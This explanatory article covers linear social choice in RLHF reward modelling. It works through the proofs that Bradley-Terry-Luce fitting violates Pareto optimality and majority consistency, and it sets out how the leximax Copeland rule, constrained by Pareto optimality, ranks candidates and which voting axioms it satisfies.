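# Leximax Copeland and linear social choice in "Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback"

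## What is linear social choice, and what goes wrong when a reward model is fitted in the usual way?

Linear social choice is a branch of voting theory in which the options are points in space, and a ranking can be the outcome only if some linear function of the coordinates produces it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to study how AI developers turn many people's judgments into a single score for a model's behaviour. The paper proved that the usual method can overrule a preference that everyone shares, and constructed a voting rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that always respects such preferences.

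The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of steering language models after their initial training on text. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each prompt-response pair a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The standard fitting method assumes the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, in which a person prefers response a to response b with probability e^(r(a)) / (e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))), where r is the reward. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% if they are equal and about 73% if a's reward is higher by 1. Developers choose the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimising a loss that adds up ln(1 + e^x) over the observed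 choices, where x is the rejected response's reward minus the chosen response's.

### Fitting a reward as an election

Maximum likelihood has a clear justification when there is one right answer and each person reports it with some error, because the errors average out over enough reports. Ge and colleagues object that alignment is often not like this, because people can disagree about a response when their values differ and nobody is mistaken. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a hypothetical example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The fitted reward for Pell Grant content therefore goes down, which benefits most users slightly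 but does much more harm to each student who depends on that information.

Fitting a single reward function means settling such a conflict, so choosing a fitting method is in effect choosing a voting rule. Voting theorists assess rules by axioms, which are conditions that a rule must meet on every possible set of ballots, and Ge and colleagues apply the same test to reward learning. This is a worst-case standard, so a rule fails if it violates an axiom on even one set of ballots, however rare.

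### The model

In linear social choice, the candidates are prompt-response pairs. Each candidate c has a known feature vector x_c, a list of d numbers. A parameter vector θ, also of length d, gives candidate c the reward ⟨θ, x_c⟩, the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The voters are the people who judge the candidates, and each submits a complete ranking of them. Together, these rankings form the profile.

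A ranking is feasible if some parameter vector θ produces it without ties. Ge and colleagues assume that every voter's ranking is feasible, so each voter behaves as if scoring the candidates with their own θ. They also require the output ranking to be feasible, whereas in ordinary voting theory any ordering of the candidates can win.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the requirement excludes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) places three candidates on a line at 0, 1 and 2, so their rewards are 0, θ and 2θ. A positive θ ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative θ ranks them 0, 1, 2. Only these two of the six possible rankings are feasible, so the middle candidate can never come first. More dimensions allow more rankings, but for a fixed dimension d, the number of feasible rankings grows only polynomially in the number of candidates,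 while the total number of rankings grows factorially.

The assumption of linearity needs some defence, because actual reward models are neural networks. A typical reward model uses a language model to convert the text into a long vector, called the embedding, and a last layer computes a weighted sum of its entries. If the embedding is frozen and only the last layer is trained, the reward is exactly linear, with the embedding as the feature vector and the weights as θ. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey by several of the same researchers, notes that in many settings developers train the embedding along with the last layer, and describes the linear model as an analytically convenient special case. The results below therefore apply directly to reward models with a frozen embedding and only by analogy to others.

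### Two axioms

Pareto optimality (PO) requires that if every voter ranks a above b, the output also ranks a above b. Every standard voting method satisfies it when all rankings are allowed. In linear social choice, some feasible ranking always satisfies it too, since any single voter's ballot is feasible and respects all the unanimous preferences. "Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" acknowledges that full agreement among many annotators is rare, but studies the axiom because a method that violates it ignores the strongest consensus signal voters can send.

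The pairwise majority consistency (PMC) ranking of a profile places a above b exactly when more than half of the voters do, for every pair. A profile has at most one PMC ranking, and it may have none because majorities can form a cycle (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a). A rule satisfies PMC if it outputs the PMC ranking whenever that ranking exists and is feasible.

The last condition matters because majority votes over feasible ballots can produce an infeasible ranking. Ge and colleagues give an example in three dimensions. Six candidates sit one unit from the origin, one in each direction along each axis, and a seventh sits at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Each of three voters has a different favourite among the six and puts the seventh candidate second. The seventh therefore beats every rival by at least two votes to one, and the PMC ranking puts it first. Its reward is a quarter of θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃, which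 is always less than the largest absolute value among the three entries. One of the other six candidates earns that largest value, so no linear reward can put the seventh candidate on top. The PMC ranking is therefore infeasible, and PMC imposes no requirement in such a case.

### Theorem 3.1 and a worked example

Theorem 3.1, the paper's main negative result, covers every rule that chooses θ to minimise the sum of a loss ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) over all voters and all pairs in which the voter ranks a above b. Such a rule fails both PO and PMC if ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex, or convex and nondecreasing. These conditions hold for BTL, where ℓ(x) = ln(1 + e^x), and for hinge loss and exponential loss. The condition on ℓ(0) excludes only losses that are already minimised by θ = 0, which ties all candidates.

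The proof uses a small example that starts with three candidates, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two of three voters rank them a, b, c and the third ranks them c, b, a, so every pair splits the voters two to one. Under BTL, the best fit for any one of these pairs is a reward gap of ln 2, about 0.69, in favor of the majority's choice. The three gaps cannot all be 0.69, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The best overall fit puts a about 0.47 above b, b about 0.47 above c, and a about 0.94 above c. Since a − b = (1, 0), the first entry of θ is about 0.47. Since b = (1, 1) also has a reward of about 0.47, the second entry is 0.

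Each candidate now gets a near-copy. Shifting a and b by (−ε, 0) gives a′ and b′, and c′ is at (−ε, δε), with ε small and δ between 0 and 1. Two voters rank the six candidates a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The third ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All three prefer c′ to c, but they disagree about every other pair. As ε shrinks, the loss for six candidates approaches four times the loss for three, plus a constant, so the fitted θ approaches (0.47, 0). At that θ, the reward of c′ is −0.47ε and the reward of c is 0. For small enough ε, the fitted reward therefore ranks c′ below c, even though all three voters prefer c′.

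Ge and colleagues don't specify ε, but it need not be tiny. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, minimising the BTL loss over all six candidates gives θ ≈ (0.42, 0.09).

| Candidate | Features | Reward for the two majority voters, θ = (1, 3) | Reward for the third voter, θ = (−1, 0) | Fitted BTL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
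| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same outcome violates PMC. Two thirds of the voters submit the ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, which makes it the PMC ranking. This ranking is feasible, but the fitted reward does not reproduce it.

In the published proof, Ge and colleagues mistakenly give θ = (1, 1) as the vector behind the majority ranking. That vector gives c′ the reward −(1 − δ)ε, which is negative, so it ranks c′ below c. The theorem still holds, because (1, t) produces the majority ranking for any t above 1/δ, as (1, 3) does in the table. If no vector produced that ranking, the example would violate the model's assumption about voters. Nasipuri and colleagues remark in a footnote that the proof contains a wrong but correctable θ, without saying which. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI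 Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, repeat the vector (1, 1) in their account of the example.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a different repair, which keeps (1, 1) and sets δ = 2. This works equally well for BTL, since the second entry of the three-candidate optimum is 0 for any δ. The survey also simulates that version, with ε = 0.01, a 60–40 split of voters and noisy answers. The share of runs in which linear BTL broke the axioms rose with the amount of data, and at 2,000 comparisons per pair it violated both PO and PMC in all thirty runs. Collecting more feedback therefore doesn't fix the problem, because the loss function is minimized at parameters that violate the axioms.

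The example can be changed so that the error falls at the top of the ranking instead of in the bottom two places. An error there matters more, because RLHF pushes a model towards the top. Multiplying every feature vector by −1, while keeping the voters' parameter vectors, reverses every voter's ranking but leaves the loss, and therefore the fitted θ, unchanged. Now all three voters prefer c to c′ and two of them rank c first, but the fitted reward puts c′ first.

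Other loss functions may require a majority share other than two thirds. Most of the formal proof shows that a suitable share always exists and that a matching δ can then be found. A separate two-candidate example covers the unusual losses in the class that are lower for a mild disagreement with the voter than for a tie.

### Why free scores avoid the problem

PO does not fail in this way when each candidate's score can be chosen freely. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) proves that maximum-likelihood fitting then satisfies a form of Pareto optimality, for BTL and many related models. The idea of the proof is that if the voters favour a over b but the fit scores b higher, swapping only those two scores would make the data more probable, so the original fit cannot have been the best one.

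Siththaranjan and colleagues find that unrestricted BTL ranks candidates by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that orders candidates by the average share of voters who prefer them to each rival. This is because, at the optimum, each candidate's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate, and the predicted rate rises with the candidate's score, so the two orderings are the same. In the example above, c′ wins an average of 47% of the votes across its five contests and c wins 27%. Unrestricted scores would put c′ level with b′ and well above c.

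A linear reward can't swap the scores of c and c′ while leaving the others in place, because in two dimensions the rewards of a and b already fix θ, and θ fixes every other reward. To rank c′ above c, with δ = 0.5 and a still ahead of b, the second entry of θ must be more than twice the first. That would give b over three quarters of a's reward, when about half would fit the votes, and would worsen the fit on all the comparisons among the three clusters. Ranking c′ and c the wrong way round adds very little to the loss by comparison, only about 0.02 per voter more than a tie would, because the two points almost coincide and their rewards are nearly equal under any moderate θ.

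Hollender and Kraiczy explain this by the limited length of θ. When voters disagree, the fit penalises a long θ, because it makes confident predictions that some voters will contradict. The fit therefore keeps θ short and points it mainly in the directions in which comparisons are many or far apart. Their example has a single voter and an explicit cap on the length of θ. The voter's vector is (ε, 1), and the candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−δ, δ), with δ much smaller than ε. The voter prefers c to b. But two of the three comparisons point almost exactly along the first axis, so the best θ of length 1 lies close to (1, 0) and ranks b above c, even though the voter's preferences are perfectly consistent.

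BTL fails PMC even when the reward class is rich enough to fit every score freely. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Majorities favour a over b, a over c and b over c, so the PMC ranking is a, b, c. But the Borda count, which BTL follows when scores are free, puts b first. The linear restriction makes BTL fail PO as well, and PO, unlike PMC, is an axiom that ordinary voting rules never fail. Using richer reward functions, such as polynomials of fixed degree, does not restore PO, and neither does using a rule that depends only on which candidate wins each majority contest.

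## How does leximax Copeland choose a ranking?

Leximax Copeland adapts a voting rule from seminar notes that A. H. Copeland wrote in 1951. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of other candidates that it beats by majority. The Copeland ranking orders the candidates from highest score to lowest. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012) defines the score differently, as wins minus losses. Both definitions give the same order as long as no contest ends in a tie, and ties cannot occur with an odd number of voters.

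When any ranking can win, Copeland's rule satisfies both PO and PMC. Nasipuri and colleagues give a short argument for PO. Suppose every voter ranks a above b. Any voter who ranks b above some other candidate x must also rank a above x, so a beats every candidate that b beats. Candidate a also beats b, so its score is at least one point higher than b's.

### An infeasible Copeland ranking

In linear social choice, there may be no parameter vector that produces the Copeland ranking. Micha's slides on this work, *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with five candidates in three dimensions: A = (20, 0, 0), B = (0, 20, 0), C = (0, 10, 10), D = (0, 0, 1) and E = (1, 0, 0). A linear reward ranks A above B only if θ₁ > θ₂, B above C only if θ₂ > θ₃, and D above E only if θ₃ > θ₁. Any two of these inequalities can hold together, but not all three.

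Each of the three preferences can nevertheless have majority support. Suppose three voters have parameter vectors (3, 2, 1), (4, 2, 5) and (1, 3, 2). Their ballots are A, B, C, E, D; A, C, B, D, E; and B, C, A, D, E. Two of the three voters rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank D above E. The Copeland scores are 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C, 1 for D and 0 for E, so the Copeland ranking is A, B, C, D, E, which is infeasible.

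### The procedure

Ge and colleagues deal with this by filling the positions one at a time from the top. Leximax Copeland works as follows:

1. Compute every candidate's Copeland score.
2. Go through the candidates from the highest score to the lowest, checking for each one whether some θ ranks it first. Give the first position to the first candidate that passes.
3. For the next position, go through the remaining candidates in the same order. Check whether some θ keeps all the earlier positions as they are and puts this candidate next. Give the position to the first candidate that passes.
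4. Repeat step 3 until every position is full.

In the five-candidate example, A, B and C take the first three positions. D has the next-highest score, but no θ can put it fourth behind A, B and C in that order. E therefore comes fourth and D last. The ranking violates the preference for D over E because the rule had already filled the higher positions.

The word "leximax" refers to the priority given to higher positions. Each feasible ranking has a list of Copeland scores, ordered from the top position down. Between two rankings, the rule picks the one with the higher score at the first position where their lists differ. A higher score at that position therefore outweighs any number of lower scores further down.

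Candidates can have equal scores, and Ge and colleagues do not specify how to break ties. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the rule as breaking ties by comparing sorted lists of victory margins, but the original definition does not include this step. With it, leximax Copeland would no longer be a C1 rule, meaning one that uses only the winner of each pairwise majority contest and not the margin of victory.

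Leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO) follows the same steps, but every check also requires θ to rank a above b whenever all the voters prefer a to b.

If every voter's ranking is feasible, LCPO always produces an output under this condition. Any voter's own ballot meets the condition, so at least one candidate passes the check for the first position. Each later position also has a candidate that passes, because the θ found in the previous check ranks all the candidates (after a tiny adjustment if any are tied), and the next candidate in that ranking passes. Without the assumption about voters, LCPO may be unable to fill even the first position, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out.

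If the Copeland ranking is feasible, LCPO returns it. This happens in the six-candidate example on which BTL fails. The Copeland scores run from 5 for a down to 0 for c, so the Copeland ranking is the same as the majority's ballot. In the simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, LCPO never violated PO at any sample size, and it never violated PMC once there were 100 comparisons per pair. Switching from BTL to LCPO corrected the bottom of the ranking, but at the largest sample size both rules still ranked a, the minority's least favourite candidate, first in every run.

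### A worked example with seven candidates

The seven-candidate profile from the discussion of PMC shows what LCPO does when the conflict is at the top. The candidate at (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) is a*, the three on the positive side of the axes are c₁⁺, c₂⁺ and c₃⁺, and the three on the negative side are c₁⁻, c₂⁻ and c₃⁻. Ge and colleagues give the three voters the parameter vectors (1, 2ε, ε), (2ε, 1, ε) and (2ε, ε, 1), with ε below 1/5, and the table uses ε = 0.1. They do not run LCPO on this profile, but it is easy to do by hand.

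| Candidate | Reward for voter 1, θ = (1, 0.2, 0.1) | Reward for voter 2, θ = (0.2, 1, 0.1) | Reward for voter 3, θ = (0.2, 0.1, 1) | Copeland score | Position under LCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a* | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 6 | 2 |
| c₁⁺ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| c₂⁺ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 3 |
| c₃⁺ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| c₃⁻ | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| c₂⁻ | −0.2 | −1 | −0.1 | 1 | 6 |
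| c₁⁻ | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 7 |

All three voters rank a* and the three positive candidates above each of the three negative ones, so they agree on 12 of the 21 pairs. They split two to one on the other nine.

LCPO first tries a*, which has the highest score, but no linear reward can rank a* first. The next candidate is c₁⁺, with a score of 5. Voter 1's parameter vector ranks c₁⁺ first and respects all 12 unanimous preferences, so c₁⁺ takes the first position.

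For second place, a* again has the highest score among the remaining candidates, and this time it passes because voter 1 ranks it second. The other five follow in order of their scores, since voter 1 also ranks them in that order. LCPO therefore returns voter 1's ballot: c₁⁺, a*, c₂⁺, c₃⁺, c₃⁻, c₂⁻, c₁⁻.

This ranking reverses one majority preference, since two of the three voters prefer a* to c₁⁺. Every feasible ranking must reverse at least one, because some candidate must come above a*. Voter 2's ballot reverses more, because it puts c₂⁺ above both a* and c₁⁺, and c₁⁻ above c₂⁻. A majority disagrees with each of these placements.

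LCPO can return a ranking that no voter submitted. Suppose that four candidates are the standard unit vectors of four-dimensional space, where every ranking is feasible, and that three voters rank them 2, 1, 3, 4; 1, 3, 2, 4; and 1, 2, 4, 3. Each voter reverses a different pair from the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and the other two voters outvote them on that pair, so LCPO returns 1, 2, 3, 4.

### Why majority votes are not enough

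In the seven-candidate example, leximax Copeland gives the same result with or without the PO condition. The general need for the condition is easier to see from a simpler repair that Ge and colleagues consider, which keeps the loss function and changes the data. This repair counts each pair once, in the direction the majority prefers, and ignores the minority's votes. The rule then minimises the sum of ℓ(r(b) − r(a)) over all pairs in which a majority ranks a above b.

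By Theorem 3.6, this achieves PMC for any nondecreasing loss that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere. If a feasible PMC ranking exists, some θ gives the majority's choice the higher reward in every pair. Multiplying that θ by a large number widens all the gaps and pushes the total loss towards its lowest possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and that pair alone has a loss of at least ℓ(0). With the six candidates on which ordinary BTL fails, θ = (100, 300) brings the total loss below 0.01, while any θ that ranks c above c′ has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Ordinary BTL cannot scale up θ in this way, because it also counts the minority's votes.

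*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) shows that training on majority-vote labels makes reward modelling implicitly implement Copeland's rule. When each candidate's score can be set freely, BTL ranks candidates by their average win rate, as the Borda count does. Majority-vote labels give every pairwise contest entirely to the majority's choice, so a candidate's average win rate equals its Copeland score divided by the number of rivals. Nasipuri and colleagues note that this result covers unrestricted rewards. A linear reward cannot always match the win rates, so the equivalence can fail.

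Theorem 3.7 states that every C1 rule, meaning one that uses only the majority relation, fails PO in linear social choice. This includes leximax Copeland without the PO condition, as well as the majority-based losses if they break ties consistently. A C1 rule that satisfied PO would have been convenient because it would also satisfy PMC. When a profile has a feasible PMC ranking, a C1 rule must give the same output as if every voter had submitted that ranking, and in that unanimous case PO allows only that ranking.

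The proof extends the seven-candidate example to nine candidates in four dimensions. Eight of them, c₁⁺ to c₄⁺ and c₁⁻ to c₄⁻, are on the axes, one unit from the origin, and the ninth, c*, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). As before, c* cannot come first under any θ.

Each of the five voters ranks one positive candidate first, c* second and the other three positive candidates next, followed by the negative candidates in the reverse order of their positive counterparts. A ballot can therefore be written as the order of its positive candidates. For example, 2134 stands for c₂⁺, c*, c₁⁺, c₃⁺, c₄⁺, c₄⁻, c₃⁻, c₁⁻, c₂⁻.

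The proof fixes the result of every majority contest. c* beats everyone, and each positive candidate beats each negative one. Among the positive candidates, c₁⁺ beats c₂⁺ and c₃⁺; c₂⁺ beats c₃⁺ and c₄⁺; c₃⁺ beats c₄⁺; and c₄⁺ beats c₁⁺. The results among the negative candidates are the reverse. A C1 rule uses only these results, and any ranking it chooses must put some candidate above c*. For each positive candidate, Ge and colleagues construct five ballots that produce these results but never rank that candidate first. Since c* is second on every ballot, all five voters prefer c* to that candidate.

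| Candidate that the rule puts above c* | Ballots under which every voter prefers c* to it |
|---|---|
| c₁⁺ | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
| c₂⁺ | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| c₃⁺ | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
| c₄⁺ | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |

If the rule ranks a negative candidate above c*, that ranking violates PO on any of the four sets of ballots, because every voter prefers c* to all the negative candidates. The rule must give the same output for all four sets, so it violates PO on at least one of them.

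The first row shows how the PO condition changes the outcome. The Copeland scores are 8 for c*, 6 for c₁⁺ and c₂⁺, 5 for c₃⁺ and c₄⁺, and at most 2 for the negative candidates. Suppose ties go to the candidate with the lower index. Leximax Copeland cannot put c* first, so it puts c₁⁺ first and c* second, although all five voters prefer c* to c₁⁺. Under LCPO, c₁⁺ cannot be first either, because it must come below c*. The next candidate, c₂⁺, can be first because the first ballot ranks it there. LCPO therefore puts c₂⁺ first and c* second, and its complete output is the ballot 2134.

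Breaking the tie in favour of c₂⁺ would make leximax Copeland satisfy PO on these ballots but violate it on the ballots in the second row. LCPO avoids the problem because, unlike a C1 rule, it distinguishes a unanimous 5–0 result from a 3–2 one.

Ge and colleagues say in their main text that the profile in this proof has an infeasible PMC ranking. The profile in their appendix has no PMC ranking, since c₁⁺, c₂⁺, c₃⁺ and c₄⁺ each beat the next and c₄⁺ beats c₁⁺. The theorem still holds, and a simpler profile does have an infeasible PMC ranking. With three voters and the ballots 2134, 3124 and 4123, majorities order the candidates c*, c₁⁺, c₂⁺, c₃⁺, c₄⁺, c₄⁻, c₃⁻, c₂⁻, c₁⁻ without a cycle, and all three voters prefer c* to c₁⁺. All three prefer c* to another positive candidate instead if each of that candidate's three positive rivals comes first on one ballot and the rest stay in numerical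 order. The majority results don't change. C1 rules therefore fail even when majorities are not cyclical.

The fourth dimension matters for this type of construction. With only three positive candidates, if one never comes first, the other two share all the first places. One of those two must then be first on at least half of the ballots, so the special candidate can't beat it by majority.

### Checking feasibility with linear programs

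Each check in the procedure comes down to whether some θ satisfies a list of required preferences. Ge and colleagues do this with a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer looks for numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. For every required preference of a over b, the program includes the inequality

⟨θ, x_a⟩ ≥ ⟨θ, x_b⟩ + 1.

The 1 is there because linear programs can't handle strict inequalities directly. It excludes no rankings, since multiplying θ by a large enough number widens every required gap to at least 1 without changing the order. Two candidates may still be tied if the list doesn't compare them, so Ge and colleagues aren't quite right that any solution produces a ranking without ties. A small enough change to θ can break such ties without reversing any required preference.

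The list for checking a candidate at a given position includes the order of the candidates already placed, the preference for the last of them over the new candidate, and the preference for the new candidate over each one not yet placed. LCPO adds every unanimous preference. With seven candidates, the positions give six inequalities and the unanimous preferences in the worked example give 12, with some overlap.

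In that example, the check of a* fails because its constraints contradict each other. Let S = θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃, so the reward of a* is S/4. Ranking a* above the three positive candidates requires S/4 ≥ θᵢ + 1 for each i, and summing these inequalities gives S ≤ −12. Ranking it above the three negative candidates requires S/4 ≥ −θᵢ + 1 for each i, and summing gives S ≥ 12/7. No S satisfies both bounds, so the program has no solution. The check of c₁⁺ succeeds, for instance with θ = (10, 2, 1), which gives the seven candidates, in LCPO's final order, rewards of 10, 3.25, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −10.

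LCPO determines the ranking but not a unique θ. The vectors (10, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) put these seven candidates in the same order, but they can order new responses differently. For example, a response at (0.05, 0, 0) scores 0.5 under (10, 2, 1) and 5 under (100, 2, 1), while a response at (0, 0.5, 0) scores 1 under both. The axioms concern only the ranked candidates, so they provide no basis for choosing between the vectors.

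With m candidates, the first position takes at most m checks, the second at most m − 1, and so on, for a total of at most m(m + 1)/2, which is of order m². Seven candidates could require up to 28 linear programs, but the worked example takes only eight because the only check that fails is the one for a* at the first position.

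## Which axioms does the rule satisfy, and which does it fail?

Ge and colleagues prove that LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity (Theorem 4.3 of "Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback"). They also show that it fails separability.

### PO and PMC

PO holds by construction, because every check in the procedure includes all the unanimous preferences.

LCPO satisfies PMC. Suppose majority votes order the m candidates without a cycle. The top candidate beats all m − 1 others, the next beats m − 2, and so on down to the last, which beats none. The Copeland ranking is therefore the PMC ranking, and LCPO returns the Copeland ranking whenever that ranking is feasible.

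### Majority consistency

LCPO satisfies majority consistency, which requires the output to rank a candidate a first whenever more than half of the voters do. In that case, a majority prefers a to each rival, so a has a Copeland score of m − 1. Every other candidate loses to a and scores at most m − 2, so LCPO checks a before the others. The check passes because the ballot of any voter who ranks a first is feasible and respects all the unanimous preferences.

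The published proof uses the condition that "at least half" of the voters rank a candidate first, which does not guarantee that LCPO ranks the candidate first. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c and another ranks b, c, a. Candidate a is first on half of the ballots, but it ties with both rivals and scores 0, while b scores 1 because both voters prefer it to c. If every ranking is feasible, LCPO puts b first. The theorem still holds because the axiom requires more than half of the voters.

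BTL fails majority consistency as well as PMC. In the earlier example, with three ballots ranking a, b, c and two ranking b, c, a, BTL with free scores violates both axioms by putting b first.

The axiom requires the majority's favourite to be ranked first, however much the minority dislikes it. If 60% of voters put a first and the other 40% put it last, LCPO must still rank a first.

### Winner monotonicity

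Winner monotonicity requires that if a is first in the output and a voter moves a up their ballot, changing nothing else, a stays first. A rule without this property could punish a response for gaining support. With a fixed order for breaking ties, the proof for LCPO has four steps:

1. Moving a up cannot lower a's Copeland score or raise anyone else's, because contests between other candidates do not change. Any candidate ahead of a in the Copeland ranking after the move was therefore ahead of it before.
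2. Before the move, no candidate was unanimously preferred to a, since LCPO put a first. The move cannot create such a preference, and it leaves unanimous preferences between other candidates alone. The only constraints it can add place a above someone.
3. Each candidate ahead of a failed its check for first place before the move. With the same constraints or more, it fails again.
4. The old output has a first, so it satisfies any added constraint. Candidate a therefore passes its check and stays first.

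Linearity limits how often winner monotonicity applies, because the voter's new ballot must also be feasible. With three candidates on a line, the only other feasible ballot is the complete reverse. No voter can then move one candidate and leave the rest in order, so the axiom holds trivially.

### Candidates that beat every rival

PMC is an all-or-nothing condition. It allows any output if majorities form a cycle anywhere or if no θ produces the majority ranking. In Micha's five-candidate example, a conflict over the last two places makes the majority ranking infeasible, so PMC doesn't constrain the first three places either.

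A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every rival by majority, and a rule is Condorcet consistent if it always ranks such a candidate first. Nasipuri and colleagues treat this as a separate axiom, and one of their examples shows why. Three voters rank four candidates: 4, 1, 2, 3; 4, 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2, 4. Candidate 4 beats each of the others by two votes to one, but the others beat one another in a cycle, so there is no PMC ranking, and a rule could satisfy PMC while putting candidate 4 last.

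LCPO does more than PMC requires. A Condorcet winner has the highest possible Copeland score, so LCPO considers it first and ranks it first if any θ can do so while respecting the unanimous preferences. This is not always possible. In the seven-candidate example, no θ ranks the Condorcet winner first, and in other cases every θ that does so violates a unanimous preference.

An example of the second kind of failure has six candidates: a* = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0), the first three unit vectors c₁, c₂ and c₃ of four-dimensional space, p = (1, 1, 1, −10) and q = (0, 0, 0, −10). Three voters have the parameter vectors (1, 0.2, 0.1, 1), (0.2, 1, 0.1, 1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1, 1). Each ranks a different cᵢ first and a* second, so a* is the Condorcet winner. All three rank p fifth and q last, so PO requires p to be above q. The parameter vector (−1, −1.1, −1.2, 1) ranks a* first, but it ranks q above p. Any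 θ that ranks p above q has θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ > 0, and the largest of those three entries then exceeds a quarter of their sum, which is the reward of a*. Every linear rule that satisfies PO therefore ranks some cᵢ above a*, and LCPO ranks c₁ first. No linear rule can satisfy both PO and Condorcet consistency, even if the latter is limited to winners that some linear reward can rank first.

Nasipuri and colleagues avoid the conflict by relaxing linearity. They add a separate correction to each candidate's linear reward and show that PO, PMC and Condorcet consistency can then all hold on every profile.

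### Is PO earned or imposed?

LCPO satisfies PO only because its definition requires it to, and Ge and colleagues write that it "trivially satisfies PO". The same constraint would make other methods satisfy PO too. For example, a developer could minimise the BTL loss over only those θ that respect every unanimous preference.

But the construction aims to show that PO is compatible with PMC in linear social choice, and for that purpose it does not matter how a rule comes to satisfy an axiom. The constraint must leave at least one feasible ranking, which the voters' own ballots guarantee, and preserve the rule's other properties. Constrained BTL satisfies PO but fails PMC. In the five-voter example above, BTL's ranking b, a, c already respects the only unanimous preference (b over c), so the constraint changes nothing and the rule still does not return the PMC ranking a, b, c.

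Showing that PO and PMC are compatible, however, is easy and does not require Copeland scores. A rule that returns the PMC ranking when one exists and is feasible, and otherwise copies the first voter's ballot, satisfies both axioms. But it makes the first voter a dictator whenever there is no feasible PMC ranking. It also fails majority consistency: if four of five voters rank w first, the first voter ranks w last, and majorities form a cycle among the other candidates, the rule can still rank w last. It fails winner monotonicity too, because moving the first voter's favourite up another ballot can break the cycle and make w the winner.

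Theorem 4.3 therefore shows more than that PO and PMC can coexist. LCPO treats all voters alike and satisfies four axioms at once. Leximax Copeland satisfies the three axioms other than PO by the same arguments, with the unanimous preferences left out, so adding the PO condition loses none of them.

### Separability

Separability requires that if two groups of voters each produce the same ranking, the two groups together also produce it. For example, a developer might expect that if annotators in each of two countries produce the same ranking, combining their data will not change it.

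LCPO fails this axiom, as does Copeland's rule in ordinary voting. Ge and colleagues prove this with an example in which seven candidates sit at the unit vectors of seven-dimensional space, where every ranking is feasible and LCPO gives the same result as Copeland's rule. In a group of five voters, the Copeland scores of candidates a to g are 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. In a group of three, they are 6, 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0. With ties broken alphabetically, LCPO ranks the candidates in order from a to g for both groups. When the groups merge, b scores 6 and a scores 5, so b moves into first place.

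The reversal can happen because Copeland scores ignore margins. In the group of five, b beats a by 4 to 1, but a has the higher score. This is because a beats the other five candidates, while b loses to both f and g by 3 to 2. The group of three prefers a to b by only 2 to 1, so b still beats a by 5 to 3 when the groups are combined. Adding the smaller group's votes also turns b's narrow losses to f and g into wins.

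An example with ties can show the same effect with only three candidates. It breaks ties by label order, and relabelling the candidates gives a similar example for any other fixed order.

| Voters | Ballots | Majority results | LCPO ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (5) | b, a, c (two); c, b, a (two); a, c, b (one) | b beats a 4–1; a beats c 3–2; c beats b 3–2 | a, b, c (all tied) |
| Second group (3) | a, b, c (two); b, a, c (one) | a beats b 2–1; a beats c 3–0; b beats c 3–0 | a, b, c |
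| Both groups (8) | All of the above | b beats a 5–3; a beats c 6–2; b beats c 5–3 | b, a, c |

### Linear Kemeny and leximax plurality

Rules that add up votes do better on separability. The Kemeny rule counts the pairwise disagreements between each possible ranking and the voters, and returns the ranking with the lowest total. Linear Kemeny does the same but considers only feasible rankings. It is separable because the totals for two groups add up, so a ranking that is best for both groups is best for their union. It also satisfies PMC because the PMC ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, so no other ranking can have a lower total.

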